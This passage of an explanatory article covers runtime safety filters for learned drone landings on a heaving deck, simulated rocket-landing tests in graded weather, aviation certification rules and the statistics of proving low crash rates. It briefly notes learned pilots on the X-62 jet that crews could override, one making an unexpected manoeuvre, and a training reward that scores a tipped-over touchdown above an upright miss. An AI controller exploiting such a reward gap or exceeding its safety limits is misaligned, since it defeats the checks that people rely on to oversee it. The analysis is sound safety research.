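A runtime safety filter has to act while the aircraft can still avoid breaking a limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit the wall yet, but it is already unsafe because it no longer has room to stop.

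A landing drone does not need to stop completely, only to slow to an acceptable touchdown speed. If it is closing on the deck at speed v and brakes steadily at a rate a, the square of its speed after a distance s is

v² − 2as

Setting this equal to v_L², the square of the acceptable touchdown speed, gives the distance it needs:

stopping distance = (v² − v_L²) ÷ (2a)

Shankar and colleagues used v_L = 0.3 metres per second and a = 0.7 metres per second squared. A drone closing at 0.8 metres per second needs (0.64 − 0.09) ÷ 1.4, or 0.39 metres, and one closing at 0.5 metres per second needs 0.11 metres. If the drone descends at 0.8 metres per second towards a deck rising at 0.3, it closes at 1.1 and needs 0.80 metres, about twice as much as over a still deck.

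The filter subtracts this distance from the available height to get a margin, h:

h = height above the deck − minimum clearance − stopping distance

The filter measures height from the drone's centre of gravity, so the minimum clearance of 0.263 metres allows for the landing gear. The filter counts the drone as safe while h is zero or more.

The braking rate is relative to the deck, so the drone must brake harder when the deck accelerates upwards. A full 70-centimetre swing at the rig's average period of 7.5 seconds has a peak acceleration of about 0.25 metres per second squared, so the drone would have to brake at 0.95 to achieve 0.7 relative to the deck. If a ship heaved 2.5 metres above and below its average height every ten seconds, the drone would have to brake at about 1.7. The team tuned the filter's constants by experiment, and another aircraft or ship would need its own.

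### When the filter aborts

It would be risky to wait until h reaches zero, because the drone would then have to brake at the full assumed rate immediately. The filter therefore also limits how fast the margin may shrink:

rate of change of h ≥ −γh

A function h used in this way is a control barrier function. Shankar and colleagues set γ to 3.6 per second, so a margin of 0.20 metres may shrink at up to 0.72 metres per second, but a margin of 0.05 metres only at 0.18. The permitted rate falls as the margin does, so an aircraft that always obeys the rule never uses up its margin. For a descending drone, the rule amounts to

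required braking = a × (1 − γh ÷ v)

At 0.8 metres per second, the drone does not have to brake until it is about 0.62 metres above the minimum clearance. At 0.50 metres it must brake at 0.36 metres per second squared, and at 0.39 metres it must brake at the full 0.7.

The Kanpur filter only tests whether the rule holds, using the acceleration the drone is actually producing, whereas many filters of this type calculate the smallest change to a command that would satisfy the rule. If h is zero or less, or the drone is braking too little, on three consecutive checks, the filter overrides the policy. It raises the drone to its hover height, holds it there for four seconds, and then hands control back. It also clears the policy's memory, so the retry starts without any record of the failed approach.

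An inspector can test this rule in much the same way as the four landing conditions in Binet and Kalra's programmed system. Another advantage, according to Hobbs and colleagues, is that the check does not depend on how the main controller works, so engineers need not verify the filter again when the controller changes. That would help after retraining. But the filter can only stop a bad descent, so the aircraft still relies on the policy to descend well.

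### Fifty-one recoveries, 81 approaches

In 31 trials, a motion capture system supplied the position data by tracking the drone and the deck with cameras around the room. In the other 20, the drone used its own downward-facing camera and a printed marker on the deck. Every trial ended in a landing, but many took more than one approach.

| Approach on which the drone landed | Motion capture (31 trials) | Onboard camera (20 trials) |
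|---|---|---|
| First | 24 (77%) | 10 (50%) |
| Second | 0 | 10 (50%) |
| Third | 3 | 0 |
| Fourth | 2 | 0 |
| Fifth | 2 | 0 |

The median time to first contact was 6.5 seconds with motion capture and 7.3 seconds with the camera. Shankar and colleagues attribute the higher retry rate with the camera to a delay in its speed estimate. That may explain the results of the first approaches, but across all approaches, the filter aborted a smaller share with the camera (10 of 30, or 33%) than with motion capture (20 of 51, or 39%).

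With motion capture, all seven drones that failed on the first approach failed again on the second. If the second approaches had failed independently at the 23% abort rate seen on first approaches, the chance of all seven failing would have been about 3 in 100,000. Something therefore linked the attempts, perhaps a rough stretch of the heave record or some difference between retries and first approaches, but the paper does not explain it. With the camera, all ten second approaches succeeded, so the cause did not affect both sets of trials in the same way.

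If the drone had carried fuel for only two approaches, seven of the 31 motion capture trials would have ended without a landing, lowering the landing rate from 100% to 77%.

The team did not fly the rig trials without the filter, so it is unclear how many of the 30 aborted descents would have ended in a hard landing, or whether the policy would have landed every time by itself.

### Speed at cut-off and speed at contact

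In 49 of the 51 landings, the drone met the team's speed limit of 0.5 metres per second, which applied when it cut thrust, not at contact. The other two were at 0.510 metres per second with motion capture and 0.543 with the camera.

The drone then fell the last few centimetres and gained speed.

| | Motion capture | Onboard camera |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed at cut-off | 0.288 m/s | 0.269 m/s |
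| Average speed at contact | 0.528 m/s | 0.631 m/s |
| Average time from cut-off to contact | 0.19 s | 0.22 s |
| Average drop | 5.8 cm | 7.2 cm |

A drone that lost all thrust at once while descending at 0.27 metres per second would reach about 1.2 metres per second after falling 7 centimetres. The actual speeds were lower because the rotors were still slowing the drone for roughly the first tenth of a second as they wound down.

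The speed at cut-off is a fair measure of the policy, because the policy has no control after that, but the landing gear has to absorb the speed at contact. Both averages at contact are above 0.5 metres per second, so probably more than half of the landings would have failed if the limit had applied at contact. Three of the camera-guided landings reached the deck at about 0.9 metres per second. All three had cut thrust at less than 0.1 metres per second, which made them among the gentlest landings by the team's measure, but they then fell for longer, 0.31 to 0.36 seconds.

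A safety claim for this drone would therefore need a limit on contact speed, and the policy's score at cut-off is not a substitute for that limit. Cutting thrust closer to the deck would shorten the fall but make the drone more likely to slide or tip.

The deck's speed had little effect on the contact speed. The deck was also moving at about its typical speed at touchdown, which suggests that the policy follows the deck and lands as soon as the drone reaches it, without waiting for a slow part of the heave. This worked on the rig because the deck rarely moved faster than about 0.3 metres per second. The policy can climb at no more than 1.0 metre per second, so a ship's deck rising at 1.6 metres per second would close on the drone at 0.6 metres per second even if the drone were climbing at full speed.

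### A speed reading half a second old

With the camera, the estimate of the drone's vertical speed lagged the true value by about 0.49 seconds. Shifting the estimates by that amount removed 91% of the variation in the error, so the cause was delay rather than noise. The height estimate was only 7 centimetres out on average, but the filter was calculating the stopping distance from an old speed.

A drone usually slows down as it nears the deck, so an old reading of its closing speed is too high. At thrust cut-off, the estimated closing speed averaged 0.53 metres per second, compared with a true speed of 0.27. These overestimates made the filter abort too early. Shankar and colleagues recalculated the margin for all ten camera-guided aborts using motion capture data and found that 6 to 37 centimetres remained each time. In eight cases the margin would never have run out. In the other two it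 went negative within the next 0.6 seconds, so the abort may have prevented a hard landing.

The team concludes that the filter erred on the safe side. That is true of these ten aborts, but the same delay makes the reading too low whenever the closing speed is increasing. If the drone descends steadily while the deck reaches the bottom of its swing and begins to rise, the true closing speed goes up at once, but the filter still uses the lower speed from half a second earlier. At 0.8 metres per second, the drone covers 0.39 metres in that time, which is the whole stopping distance at that speed, so it could use up all its room to slow down before the change appeared in the filter's data.

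The size of the error depends on how sharply the deck accelerates. The table assumes a drone that descends steadily, a filter reading of 0.8 metres per second and a deck at its greatest upward acceleration. The filter would calculate a stopping distance of 0.39 metres in every case.

| Heave above and below the average | Period | True closing speed | True stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 m (the rig's full range) | 7.5 s | 0.92 m/s | 0.54 m |
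| 0.5 m | 8 s | 0.95 m/s | 0.58 m |
| 2.5 m | 10 s | 1.28 m/s | 1.11 m |

On the rig, the drone's own slowing usually had a larger effect than the deck's acceleration, so the estimate tended to be too high. In a severe sea, the deck's acceleration could easily have the larger effect. Requiring three failed checks in a row adds another tenth of a second of delay.

The recalculation also covered only the descents that the filter aborted, so it could not reveal missed warnings among the descents that the filter allowed. At least one of those descents probably should have triggered a warning. In the camera trial with the 0.543 metres per second cut-off, the speed estimate had failed and read zero throughout the descent. The filter therefore calculated that the drone needed no room to slow down, and that its margin was positive all the way to the deck. The drone actually needed about 15 centimetres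 to slow to 0.3 metres per second, but it was within 7 centimetres of the surface. The policy used the same faulty estimate, so the fault disabled both the controller and the filter that was meant to check it.

#### Allowing for the delay

Commands that take effect late cause a similar problem to late sensor readings, because in both cases the filter checks a situation that no longer exists when the aircraft responds. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) describes a simulated Segway that had to stay within half a metre of its starting point. An ordinary filter succeeded at 40 updates a second but failed at 20, and also failed with a delay of 30 milliseconds. The Kanpur filter runs at 20 updates a second, and its speed delay is 16 times as long as the Segway's, but the figures don't transfer directly because a Segway falls over if left alone, while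 a drone's autopilot keeps it level.

The usual remedy for input delay is to predict the situation when the command will take effect. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (Kiss, Daş and colleagues, 2026) adds a margin for prediction errors. *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment* (Molnar, Kiss and colleagues, 2021) applies the approach to surroundings that move by themselves, which is closer to the problem of a heaving deck.

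Their example is a simulated car following another with a one-second delay. When the filter ignored the delay, the car broke its safety limit even though the car ahead was driving at constant speed. When the filter predicted both cars' positions, assuming that the car ahead would keep its speed, the following car was safe until the one ahead braked at 2 metres per second squared. The filter that stayed safe throughout allowed for the hardest braking it might meet, which Molnar and colleagues set at 2.5. For a delay τ and a greatest acceleration A, the allowances are

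speed error ≤ A × τ, position error ≤ A × τ² ÷ 2

A landing filter could work in the same way. The drone can measure its own acceleration, so software could update the drone's part of the old speed estimate, which would probably remove many of the early aborts. The filter would then add a worst-case allowance for the deck's motion. With a delay of 0.49 seconds, that allowance would be 0.12 metres per second on the rig and 0.48 on the ship that heaves 2.5 metres either way. The larger allowance would cause many more aborts, so shortening the delay would be much better than increasing the allowance. The filter would also need to reject a speed reading that is stuck at zero. Shankar and colleagues leave checks on the age and validity of the estimate to future work.

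### What the rig left out

The deck only heaved, so the landings did not test the policy or the filter against roll or pitch. The filter checks only vertical motion, so it would not stop the drone from drifting sideways into a hangar. The heave record was realistically irregular, but the team scaled it down to fit the rig.

The trials took place indoors, so they tested neither the policy nor the filter in wind or airwake. The stopping distance assumes that the drone can always brake at 0.7 metres per second squared relative to the deck. A 15% loss of thrust, the most that the Canadian frigate experiment found, would make a hovering drone accelerate downwards at about 1.5 metres per second squared, about twice the braking that the filter relies on. The drone might have enough spare thrust to compensate, but that would have to be measured behind a real ship. Kiss and colleagues also note that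 it can be possible to satisfy a safety limit and a limit on the controls separately but not together.

The drone also had clear, still air to climb into after each abort, which it would not have beside a hangar.

### A related filter on an F-16

Runtime filters already protect crewed aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. As the jet dived, its automatic ground collision avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

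That system takes over completely when it predicts a crash. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a more gradual filter, Guardrails, on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. In September 2024, a human pilot tried to break limits on g-force, altitude and position in 14 tests over five flights at Edwards Air Force Base in California.

Guardrails first simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180° turn, from the aircraft's present position. The closest that this turn would bring the aircraft to any limit gives the margin h. The filter then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

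command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

When the aircraft is far from every limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. λ rises to 1 as the margin shrinks to zero. Unlike the Kanpur filter, Guardrails can hold an aircraft near a limit for some time without making it turn away.

The jet stayed between its altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet, and inside its permitted airspace even when the pilot repeatedly rolled towards the boundary. Singletary and colleagues report success in all 14 tests, but the measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. Guardrails had capped the command at the limit, but the aircraft overshot because its controls responded in a more complicated way than the filter's model allowed for. The jet also bounced gently near the altitude limits as control shifted between the pilot and the filter, and it lost speed rapidly in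 some tests because no limit prevented this.

The tests show that a filter based on control barrier functions can run on a full-size jet and restrain a pilot who is trying to defeat it. This is good evidence for learned control too, since the filter does not depend on where the unsafe commands come from. A determined test pilot may also challenge the filter more than a policy trained to behave well.

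The jet had to stay above a fixed altitude floor, with thousands of feet to spare. A drone landing on a ship has to touch a moving deck, so its filter must allow contact but prevent hard contact, with only tens of centimetres to spare. Guardrails also used a model that ignores wind. To use the same method beside a ship, engineers would have to simulate the escape manoeuvre through the airwake, over a deck whose future motion is uncertain.

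The flights also do not show how a learned pilot would react to a filter. A human pilot understands why the aircraft is not following commands, but a policy that never met the filter in training may respond badly when the aircraft does something other than what it commanded. The policy and the filter could then work against each other near a limit. The Kanpur team avoided most of this problem by taking control away from the policy completely and clearing its memory before each retry.

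Learned pilots have flown the same jet, but with people on board to take over. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, describes 2023 dogfights against crewed F-16s in which safety pilots could switch off the AI but never had to. Aerospace America reports that learned pilots dodged simulated missiles in about six flights in autumn 2025. The crew took over if a learned pilot exceeded its safety parameters. In one flight, the AI unexpectedly rolled right and pushed the nose down to turn left, lifting the crew out of their seats.

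In April 2026 the Test Pilot School put an outside developer's autonomous agent on the jet and tested safety rules meant to keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by their users. Kohler's official account, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, gives no results and no indication of whether the rules ever had to restrain the agent.

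## One hundred thousand simulated landings in graded weather

The Kanpur drone flew in still air. Strong wind is hard to arrange for real trials, so researchers usually simulate it. In October 2026 Chowdhury and Joshi reported 100,000 simulated flights by a learned controller in calm to severe weather. The vehicle was a rocket landing on a fixed pad, so the results apply to neither a drone nor a ship. They are useful here because the study counts crashes and timeouts separately for each level of weather severity.

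### How the simulator builds its weather

The rocket starts 1,000 to 1,500 units to one side of the pad and 900 to 1,300 units up. The units have no fixed size in metres, so the simulated wind speeds can't be converted to knots. The simulator runs at 60 frames a second, and the policy decides every third frame whether to fire the engine and which way to tilt.

Each flight has a severity level between 0 and 1. The simulator sets it to 0 in 15% of flights and draws it evenly from the whole range in the rest. At the highest level, the steady wind blows at 0.6 to 1.5 units per frame in a random direction. It also changes with height:

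wind at height z = reference wind × (z ÷ 300)^α

The exponent α varies between 0.1 and 0.3 from flight to flight. At pad height, the wind speed is 73% of the reference speed when α is 0.1 and 39% when α is 0.3.

The simulator then adds turbulence. Very fast gusts would average out, so each value depends on the one before:

next turbulence = a × present turbulence + σ√(1 − a²) × random number

Here σ is the strength of the turbulence and a is between 0.975 and 0.99, so a push fades over roughly a second. Separate gusts build up and die away over 1 to 2.7 seconds. At the highest gust rate, about two begin during a typical 26-second flight.

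The severity level also controls the errors in the policy's readings and a delay of up to two frames before a command takes effect. At the highest level, engine thrust can be off by 6% and air resistance by 25%. The policy never receives the wind speed, and unlike the Kanpur policy, it has no memory, so it cannot estimate the wind from a series of readings.

One number scales all of these conditions, so strong wind in the simulator tends to come with heavy turbulence, noisy sensors and slow commands. This makes the test demanding, but it also makes the cause of each failure hard to identify. The rocket landed successfully in 97.76% of flights with no command delay and 88.27% of flights with a two-frame delay (a thirtieth of a second), but the delay had almost no effect when Chowdhury and Joshi controlled for the other variables in a regression. Mean wind speed had the strongest association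 with the outcome, and an increase of one standard deviation cut the odds of success by about three quarters. The regression also linked stronger gusts with more successes, probably because the variables rise and fall together.

At sea, these conditions can occur separately, which a single severity scale cannot represent. Fog can block a camera's view when there is hardly any wind, and a gale can blow under a clear sky.

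### Where the failures occurred

Of the 100,000 flights, 96,656 succeeded, 3,237 ended in a failed touchdown and 107 timed out. The failure rate below combines failed touchdowns and timeouts.

| Weather level | Flights | Failed touchdowns | Timeouts | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (calm) | 15,218 | 177 | 0 | 1.16% |
| Above 0, up to 0.2 | 17,059 | 202 | 0 | 1.18% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 16,936 | 156 | 0 | 0.92% |
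| 0.4 to 0.6 | 16,825 | 167 | 0 | 0.99% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 17,097 | 628 | 2 | 3.68% |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 16,865 | 1,907 | 105 | 11.93% |

About 1% of flights fail at weather levels up to 0.6. The rate is the same in calm weather, so better weather would not prevent these failures. Above 0.6, the failure rate climbs steeply. Within the worst band alone, it rises from 8.8% in the lower half to 15.1% in the upper half.

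On average, one flight in 935 timed out, but 105 of the 107 timeouts happened in the worst weather band. The rate there was one in 161, compared with about one in 42,000 in all the other weather combined. A ship's crew who knew only the average might not plan for a timeout in a storm, when a second approach is also least likely to work.

In 31 of the timeouts, the rocket was still in the air but out of fuel, so it would have crashed if the simulation had continued. The other 76 rockets still had fuel, and an aircraft in that position might have been able to try again or divert.

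In 2,677 of the failed touchdowns (83%), the rocket kept within the speed limits but missed the pad. That might do no damage on open ground, but a similar miss on a ship could put the aircraft into the hangar or the sea.

### The same controller in two operators' weather

The overall failure rate is the average of the failure rates in each weather band, weighted by the share of flights in that band. The test had almost equal numbers of flights in each band, but a real operator's flights are unlikely to be spread so evenly. The table applies the same failure rates to two invented operators, one sheltered and one exposed.

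| | Published test | Sheltered operator | Exposed operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of flights at level 0 | 15.2% | 40% | 5% |
| Above 0, up to 0.2 | 17.1% | 30% | 5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 16.9% | 15% | 10% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 16.8% | 10% | 15% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 17.1% | 4% | 25% |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 16.9% | 1% | 40% |
| **Overall failure rate** | **3.34%** | **1.32%** | **6.05%** |
| **Timeouts per 100,000 flights** | **107** | **7** | **252** |

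With the same controller, the exposed operator has more than four times the failure rate and nearly 40 times as many timeouts. The published 3.34% is wrong for both operators because it depends as much on the weather the researchers sampled as on the policy.

The reweighted rates are also rough, because they assume each operator's weather is spread evenly within a band. If all the exposed operator's flights in the worst band were in the upper half of that band, the overall failure rate would be 7.3%.

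An operating limit on wind speed could reduce the failure rate. In mean winds above 1.2 units per frame, 32% of flights failed. If the operator allowed landings only in mean winds up to 0.9, 1.4% of the remaining flights would fail. However, this limit would rule out 13% of flights, and an aircraft already in the air when the wind rose would still have to land somewhere.

### A touchdown at 50.7 degrees

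A touchdown counted as a success if the rocket was within 16 units of the pad's centre and moving at no more than 0.2 units per frame downwards and 0.25 horizontally. There was no limit on tilt, so one rocket that touched down at 50.7° from vertical counted as a success. A real rocket would probably fall over at that angle, and a helicopter's rotor would hit the deck.

The training reward has the same gap. A success earned 40 points, up to 10 more for a soft touchdown, and 5 × (1 − tilt ÷ 10°). At a tilt of 50.7°, the last term is about −20, so the total is 20 to 30 points. A failed touchdown lost at least 15 points. The reward was therefore far higher for touching down on the pad at an angle that would tip the vehicle over than for landing upright just outside the pad.

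Chowdhury and Joshi acknowledge the problem and propose a stricter measure that adds a 10° tilt limit. They give no success rate for it because their summary statistics do not determine it exactly. However, those statistics show that 5% of the successful landings were tilted by more than 10.1°, so at most 91.8% of all flights could pass. The stricter measure would therefore raise the failure rate from 3.3% to at least 8.2% for the same flights.

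In a companion study, *Curriculum-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Far-Range Rocket Landing* (2026), the same researchers trained and tested a policy without gusts or other random weather. It met a 10° tilt limit, a stricter vertical speed limit and the other two conditions in 99,980 of 100,000 flights (99.98%). The policy trained for bad weather failed far more often, even in calm flights. The gap has several possible causes, including the policies' different training and the air resistance that the weather simulator applies even at level 0.

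### What the confidence interval leaves out

Chowdhury and Joshi give a 95% confidence interval of 96.54% to 96.77% for the success rate. The interval accounts for random variation in the simulated flights, so another 100,000 flights with the same policy and simulator would probably have a very similar success rate. Adding the tilt limit would lower the success rate by at least 4.8 percentage points, more than 20 times the width of the interval.

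All the flights used one trained policy, and retraining it with a different seed could also change the result. A change of one percentage point would put the success rate well outside the published interval.

Errors in the simulator would matter most in bad weather. The failure rate was 11.5% in mean winds of 0.9 to 1.2 units per frame and 31.9% above that. If the simulator understated the effect of wind by a quarter, many flights in the lower range would belong in the higher one.

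The simulator has no rain, ice, spray or airwake. The test weather also came from the same ranges as the training weather, so the test provides no evidence about conditions just beyond the highest level.

### When simulation counts as evidence

Aviation regulators already accept simulation as part of the evidence for automatic landing on runways. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out its requirements in *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022). An applicant has to demonstrate both the average risk, with all conditions varying as they would in service, and the limit risk, with one condition held at its worst. For example, the outer landing gear may stray more than 21 metres from the runway's centre line at most once in a million landings on average, and once in 100,000 in the limit case. When the condition held at its worst is wind, EASA adjusts the limit figure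 for how often such wind occurs. A similar pair of requirements would suit ship landings, because good average performance would not make up for poor performance in the worst conditions.

The applicant must also check the simulation against real flights, typically about 100 landings. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued similar guidance in May 2026, *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing*. The FAA suggests comparing the simulator's output with time histories, which are recordings of the aircraft's motion throughout a flight. This is a stronger check than comparing success rates, because two simulator errors can cancel out and still give the right rate.

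Some of the flights have to be near the edge of the envelope. Both regulators want tests at the full steady wind limit, but may accept at least four landings at 80% or more of it if the system still performs well there. They also restrict how far simulation can extend flight results to higher airfields. Test landings at 5,000 feet can support approval up to 8,000 feet, and landings at 9,000 feet up to 10,000. At 11,000 feet and above, they give no credit for simulation. A navy could set similar restrictions for wind and deck motion, and perhaps stricter ones for learned controllers.

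The simulated weather should also reflect real records. One of the FAA's wind models takes its wind frequencies from about 2,000 flights by UK airlines, and the FAA asks for separate tests in known severe wind shear.

Testing at the limits is dangerous, so a team may want to start in safer conditions. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) describes a learned controller for J-turns, in which a reversing car spins round to face the other way. The researchers used simulation to choose the least risky conditions for the real trials. The car's peak sideslip, the angle between where it points and where it is going, was 87.6°, close to the simulated 85°. Comparing the simulated and real data also revealed a defect that neither had revealed alone. But the real car reached only 5.6 metres per second, 44% of the 12.8 reached in simulation. The trials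 were a sensible first step, but a ship trial at the same percentage of the wind limit would fall well short of the regulators' 80%.

Paired flights, in which a real flight and a simulated one share the same conditions, can also correct a larger set of simulations. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses a method that, in its simplest form, is

estimated success rate = simulated success rate + average of (real result − simulated result) over the pairs

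Suppose a drone lands in 95% of 10,000 simulations. In 50 paired flights, the simulator predicts 48 landings and the real drone makes 45, so the correction is −6 percentage points and the estimate becomes 89%. The estimate is still imprecise because the correction comes from only 50 flights. The paired flights must also cover the same range of weather as the simulations, since 50 flights in light wind would not correct the simulator's errors in a gale.

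Engineers who already have the flight data can adjust a simulator until it matches, so they should record their predictions before the flight. Contact speed and position error are better to predict than crash rates, because both can be measured on every landing, while checking a crash rate means crashing aircraft. The team can write down the expected range of each for a given wind and deck motion before flying. The Kanpur simulation, which greatly underestimated the drone's closing speed at thrust cut-off, would probably have failed such a test within the first few landings.

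## How many landings a crash-rate claim needs

Suppose a navy wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that a controller crashes in fewer than one in 1,000 approaches. If it relies on flight trials alone, it needs 2,995 approaches without a crash. If there is one crash, it needs 4,742 approaches in total.

### Counting approaches without a crash

If every approach has the same chance p of ending in a crash, and the approaches are independent, the chance of n approaches in a row without a crash is (1 − p)^n. A controller that is not safe enough can still get through a trial by luck. Asking for 95% confidence means limiting the chance of that luck to 5%:

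(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

For small p this is very close to 3 ÷ p. If the trial includes one crash, the chance of seeing no more than one must be at most 5%:

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) ≤ 0.05

| Claimed crash rate | Approaches needed with no crash | With one crash | With two crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
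| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 |

The German team on the Bonn made about 300 landings in 30 flying hours, so 2,995 approaches would take roughly 300 hours at the same pace. That is a lot of flying, but feasible for a small drone.

The team has to decide how many crashes the test will allow before the first flight. If it plans for 2,995 approaches but extends the test to 4,742 after one crash, a controller with a true crash rate of 1 in 1,000 approaches has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

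The controller also has to be much safer than the claim requires if it is to have a good chance of passing. A controller that crashes on average once in 2,000 approaches is twice as safe as required, but it has a 78% chance of crashing at least once in 2,995 approaches. If it crashes on average once in 10,000 approaches, the chance is still 26%.

No number of landings can show that the crash rate is zero. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (2026) makes this point about a learned drone-racing policy that has to overtake another drone while staying out of its airflow. The researchers simulated repeated flights from the same starting position, treated each as an independent trial, and used a confidence interval to decide when they had run enough.

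### What the physical trials support

Assuming independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the crash rate after n trials with no crashes is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For the 51 landings at Kanpur, the limit is 5.7%. The table applies the same 95% limit to other outcomes.

| Trials | Outcome counted | Number seen | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanpur rig | Drone lost | 0 of 51 | 5.7% |
| Kanpur rig | Thrust cut at more than 0.5 m/s | 2 of 51 | 11.8% |
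| Wave pool | Did not stay on the pad | 1 of 53 | 8.6% |
| Motion rig | Did not stay on the pad | 11 of 358 | 5.0% |

The motion rig had 11 failures and the Kanpur rig had none, but the motion rig's upper limit on the failure rate is slightly lower because it had seven times as many trials. None of these results comes close to supporting a claimed rate of one in 1,000.

The Kanpur figure is per recovery, whereas the navy's claim is per approach. Shankar and colleagues needed 81 approaches for their 51 landings, which would lower the limit to 3.6% per approach, but the other 30 approaches were aborts that never reached the deck. A controller that aborted every approach would never crash, but it would also never land, so a crash rate per approach means little without the abort rate.

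### Adding timeouts and aborts

Let c be the chance that an approach ends in a crash, and t the chance that it ends in an abort or timeout after which the aircraft can try again. The aircraft reaches its second approach with probability t and its third with probability t². If it may make up to k approaches, its chance of crashing at some point is

c + tc + t²c + … + t^(k−1)c = c(1 − t^k) ÷ (1 − t)

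It fails to recover only if all k approaches end in an abort or timeout, and the chance of that is t^k.

With c = 0.1%, t = 10% and three approaches, the chance of a crash is 0.111% and the chance of non-recovery is 0.1%. Retries therefore appear to add very little risk for their benefit. They raise the crash risk by about a tenth and reduce the chance of non-recovery from one in ten to one in 1,000.

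The calculation assumes that approaches fail independently. If a sea that makes the first approach fail also makes the second and third fail, the extra attempts don't help, and the non-recovery rate stays at 10%. Weaker dependence also raises the rate. Suppose that one recovery in 20 takes place in a sea that makes every approach fail, and that in other seas 5.3% of approaches fail independently. The average failure rate on a first approach is still 10%, but 5% of recoveries now end without a landing, 50 times the rate for independent approaches.

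The 31 Kanpur trials that used motion capture show how inaccurate the formula can be. Seven of the 31 first approaches (23%) ended in an abort.

| Approaches allowed | Non-recoveries predicted by t^k | Trials that would not have landed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 7 of 31 (23%) |
| 2 | 5.1% | 7 of 31 (23%) |
| 3 | 1.2% | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| 4 | 0.3% | 2 of 31 (6%) |

After an abort, the next approach also ended in an abort 13 times out of 20. Using that 65% for retries gives 23% × 65% × 65%, or about 10% non-recoveries after three approaches, which is much closer to what happened. In the camera trials, by contrast, every retry succeeded. A team therefore needs to measure t separately for retries.

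The crash formula has a similar weakness, because a second approach may be riskier than the first. The aircraft may have less fuel, and the light may be fading. Crashes during an abort should be counted in c.

### Why landings on one day are not independent

A trial team can make hundreds of landings in a day, but those landings share the same sea and wind conditions, aircraft and sensor calibration. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that the usual model of failures assumes independent trials with a constant chance of failure. Landings made in a single day at sea can violate both assumptions.

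Suppose a controller never crashes in most seas but crashes on 10% of approaches in one kind of sea, which occurs on one day in 20. Its average crash rate is 0.5%, five times the claimed limit. If the team made 3,000 approaches on 3,000 randomly chosen days, the chance of seeing no crashes would be about 3 in 10 million. If the team instead made 300 approaches on each of ten randomly chosen days, it would have a 60% chance of never meeting that sea, in which case it would report 3,000 approaches without a crash.

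The zero-failure formula also gives the number of days a trial needs. To have a 95% chance of including sea conditions that occur on one day in 20, the team needs 59 randomly chosen days, however many landings it makes on each. In practice the days are not random, because crews tend to schedule trials for weather they expect to be able to fly in.

If an assessor doubts that tests are independent, running more tests without a failure can eventually lower their confidence in the software. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, modelled an assessor who thinks that one failure may make the next more likely, for example when an aircraft flies into turbulent weather. In their example, the assessor starts 75% confident that the software fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and wants to show that it fails less than once in 10,000. As tests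 without a failure accumulate, the assessor's confidence rises at first, then falls.

Confidence that the software is reliable falls because a very long clean record has two explanations. The software may be reliable, or the tests may be easier than real operation or scored in a way that misses failures. If the assessor gives the second explanation any weight at the start, it eventually outweighs the first. For example, a landing trial could produce a clean record because it was held only in moderate seas or scored by a sensor that misses hard contacts.

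In the same model, a few isolated failures let confidence grow again, because a failure between two successes is evidence against the idea that all the tests succeed or fail together. Consecutive failures take more testing to make up for than the same number spread out. A report of a landing trial should therefore give the order and date of every abort and crash as well as the totals.

### Why testing cannot show a very low crash rate

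One crash in 1,000 approaches is a modest target by aviation standards. If an approach takes six minutes, that rate equals one crash in 100 flying hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, class anything worse than one failure in 1,000 hours as low reliability. They were concerned with software whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. Such software would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, between failures. Seeing one failure would take over a million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

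EASA's limit for automatic runway landings, an average of one large sideways deviation per million landings, falls between these two targets. Demonstrating that rate through flights alone would take about 3 million landings without a failure, or about 3,000 trials the size of the one on HMS Queen Elizabeth.

Fixing faults as they appear still requires impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which programmers removed bugs one at a time and the failure rate fell after each fix. They extrapolated the trend to the required failure rate. For one program, reaching that rate meant removing 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

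Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a bad fix can make a program less reliable, without limit. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time without a failure. The problem is probably worse for a learned controller, because retraining can change every weight in the network, while fixing a bug usually changes a few lines of code.

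They also calculated what a clean record implies about the future. For an assessor with no prior knowledge, after t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of lasting another t hours is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

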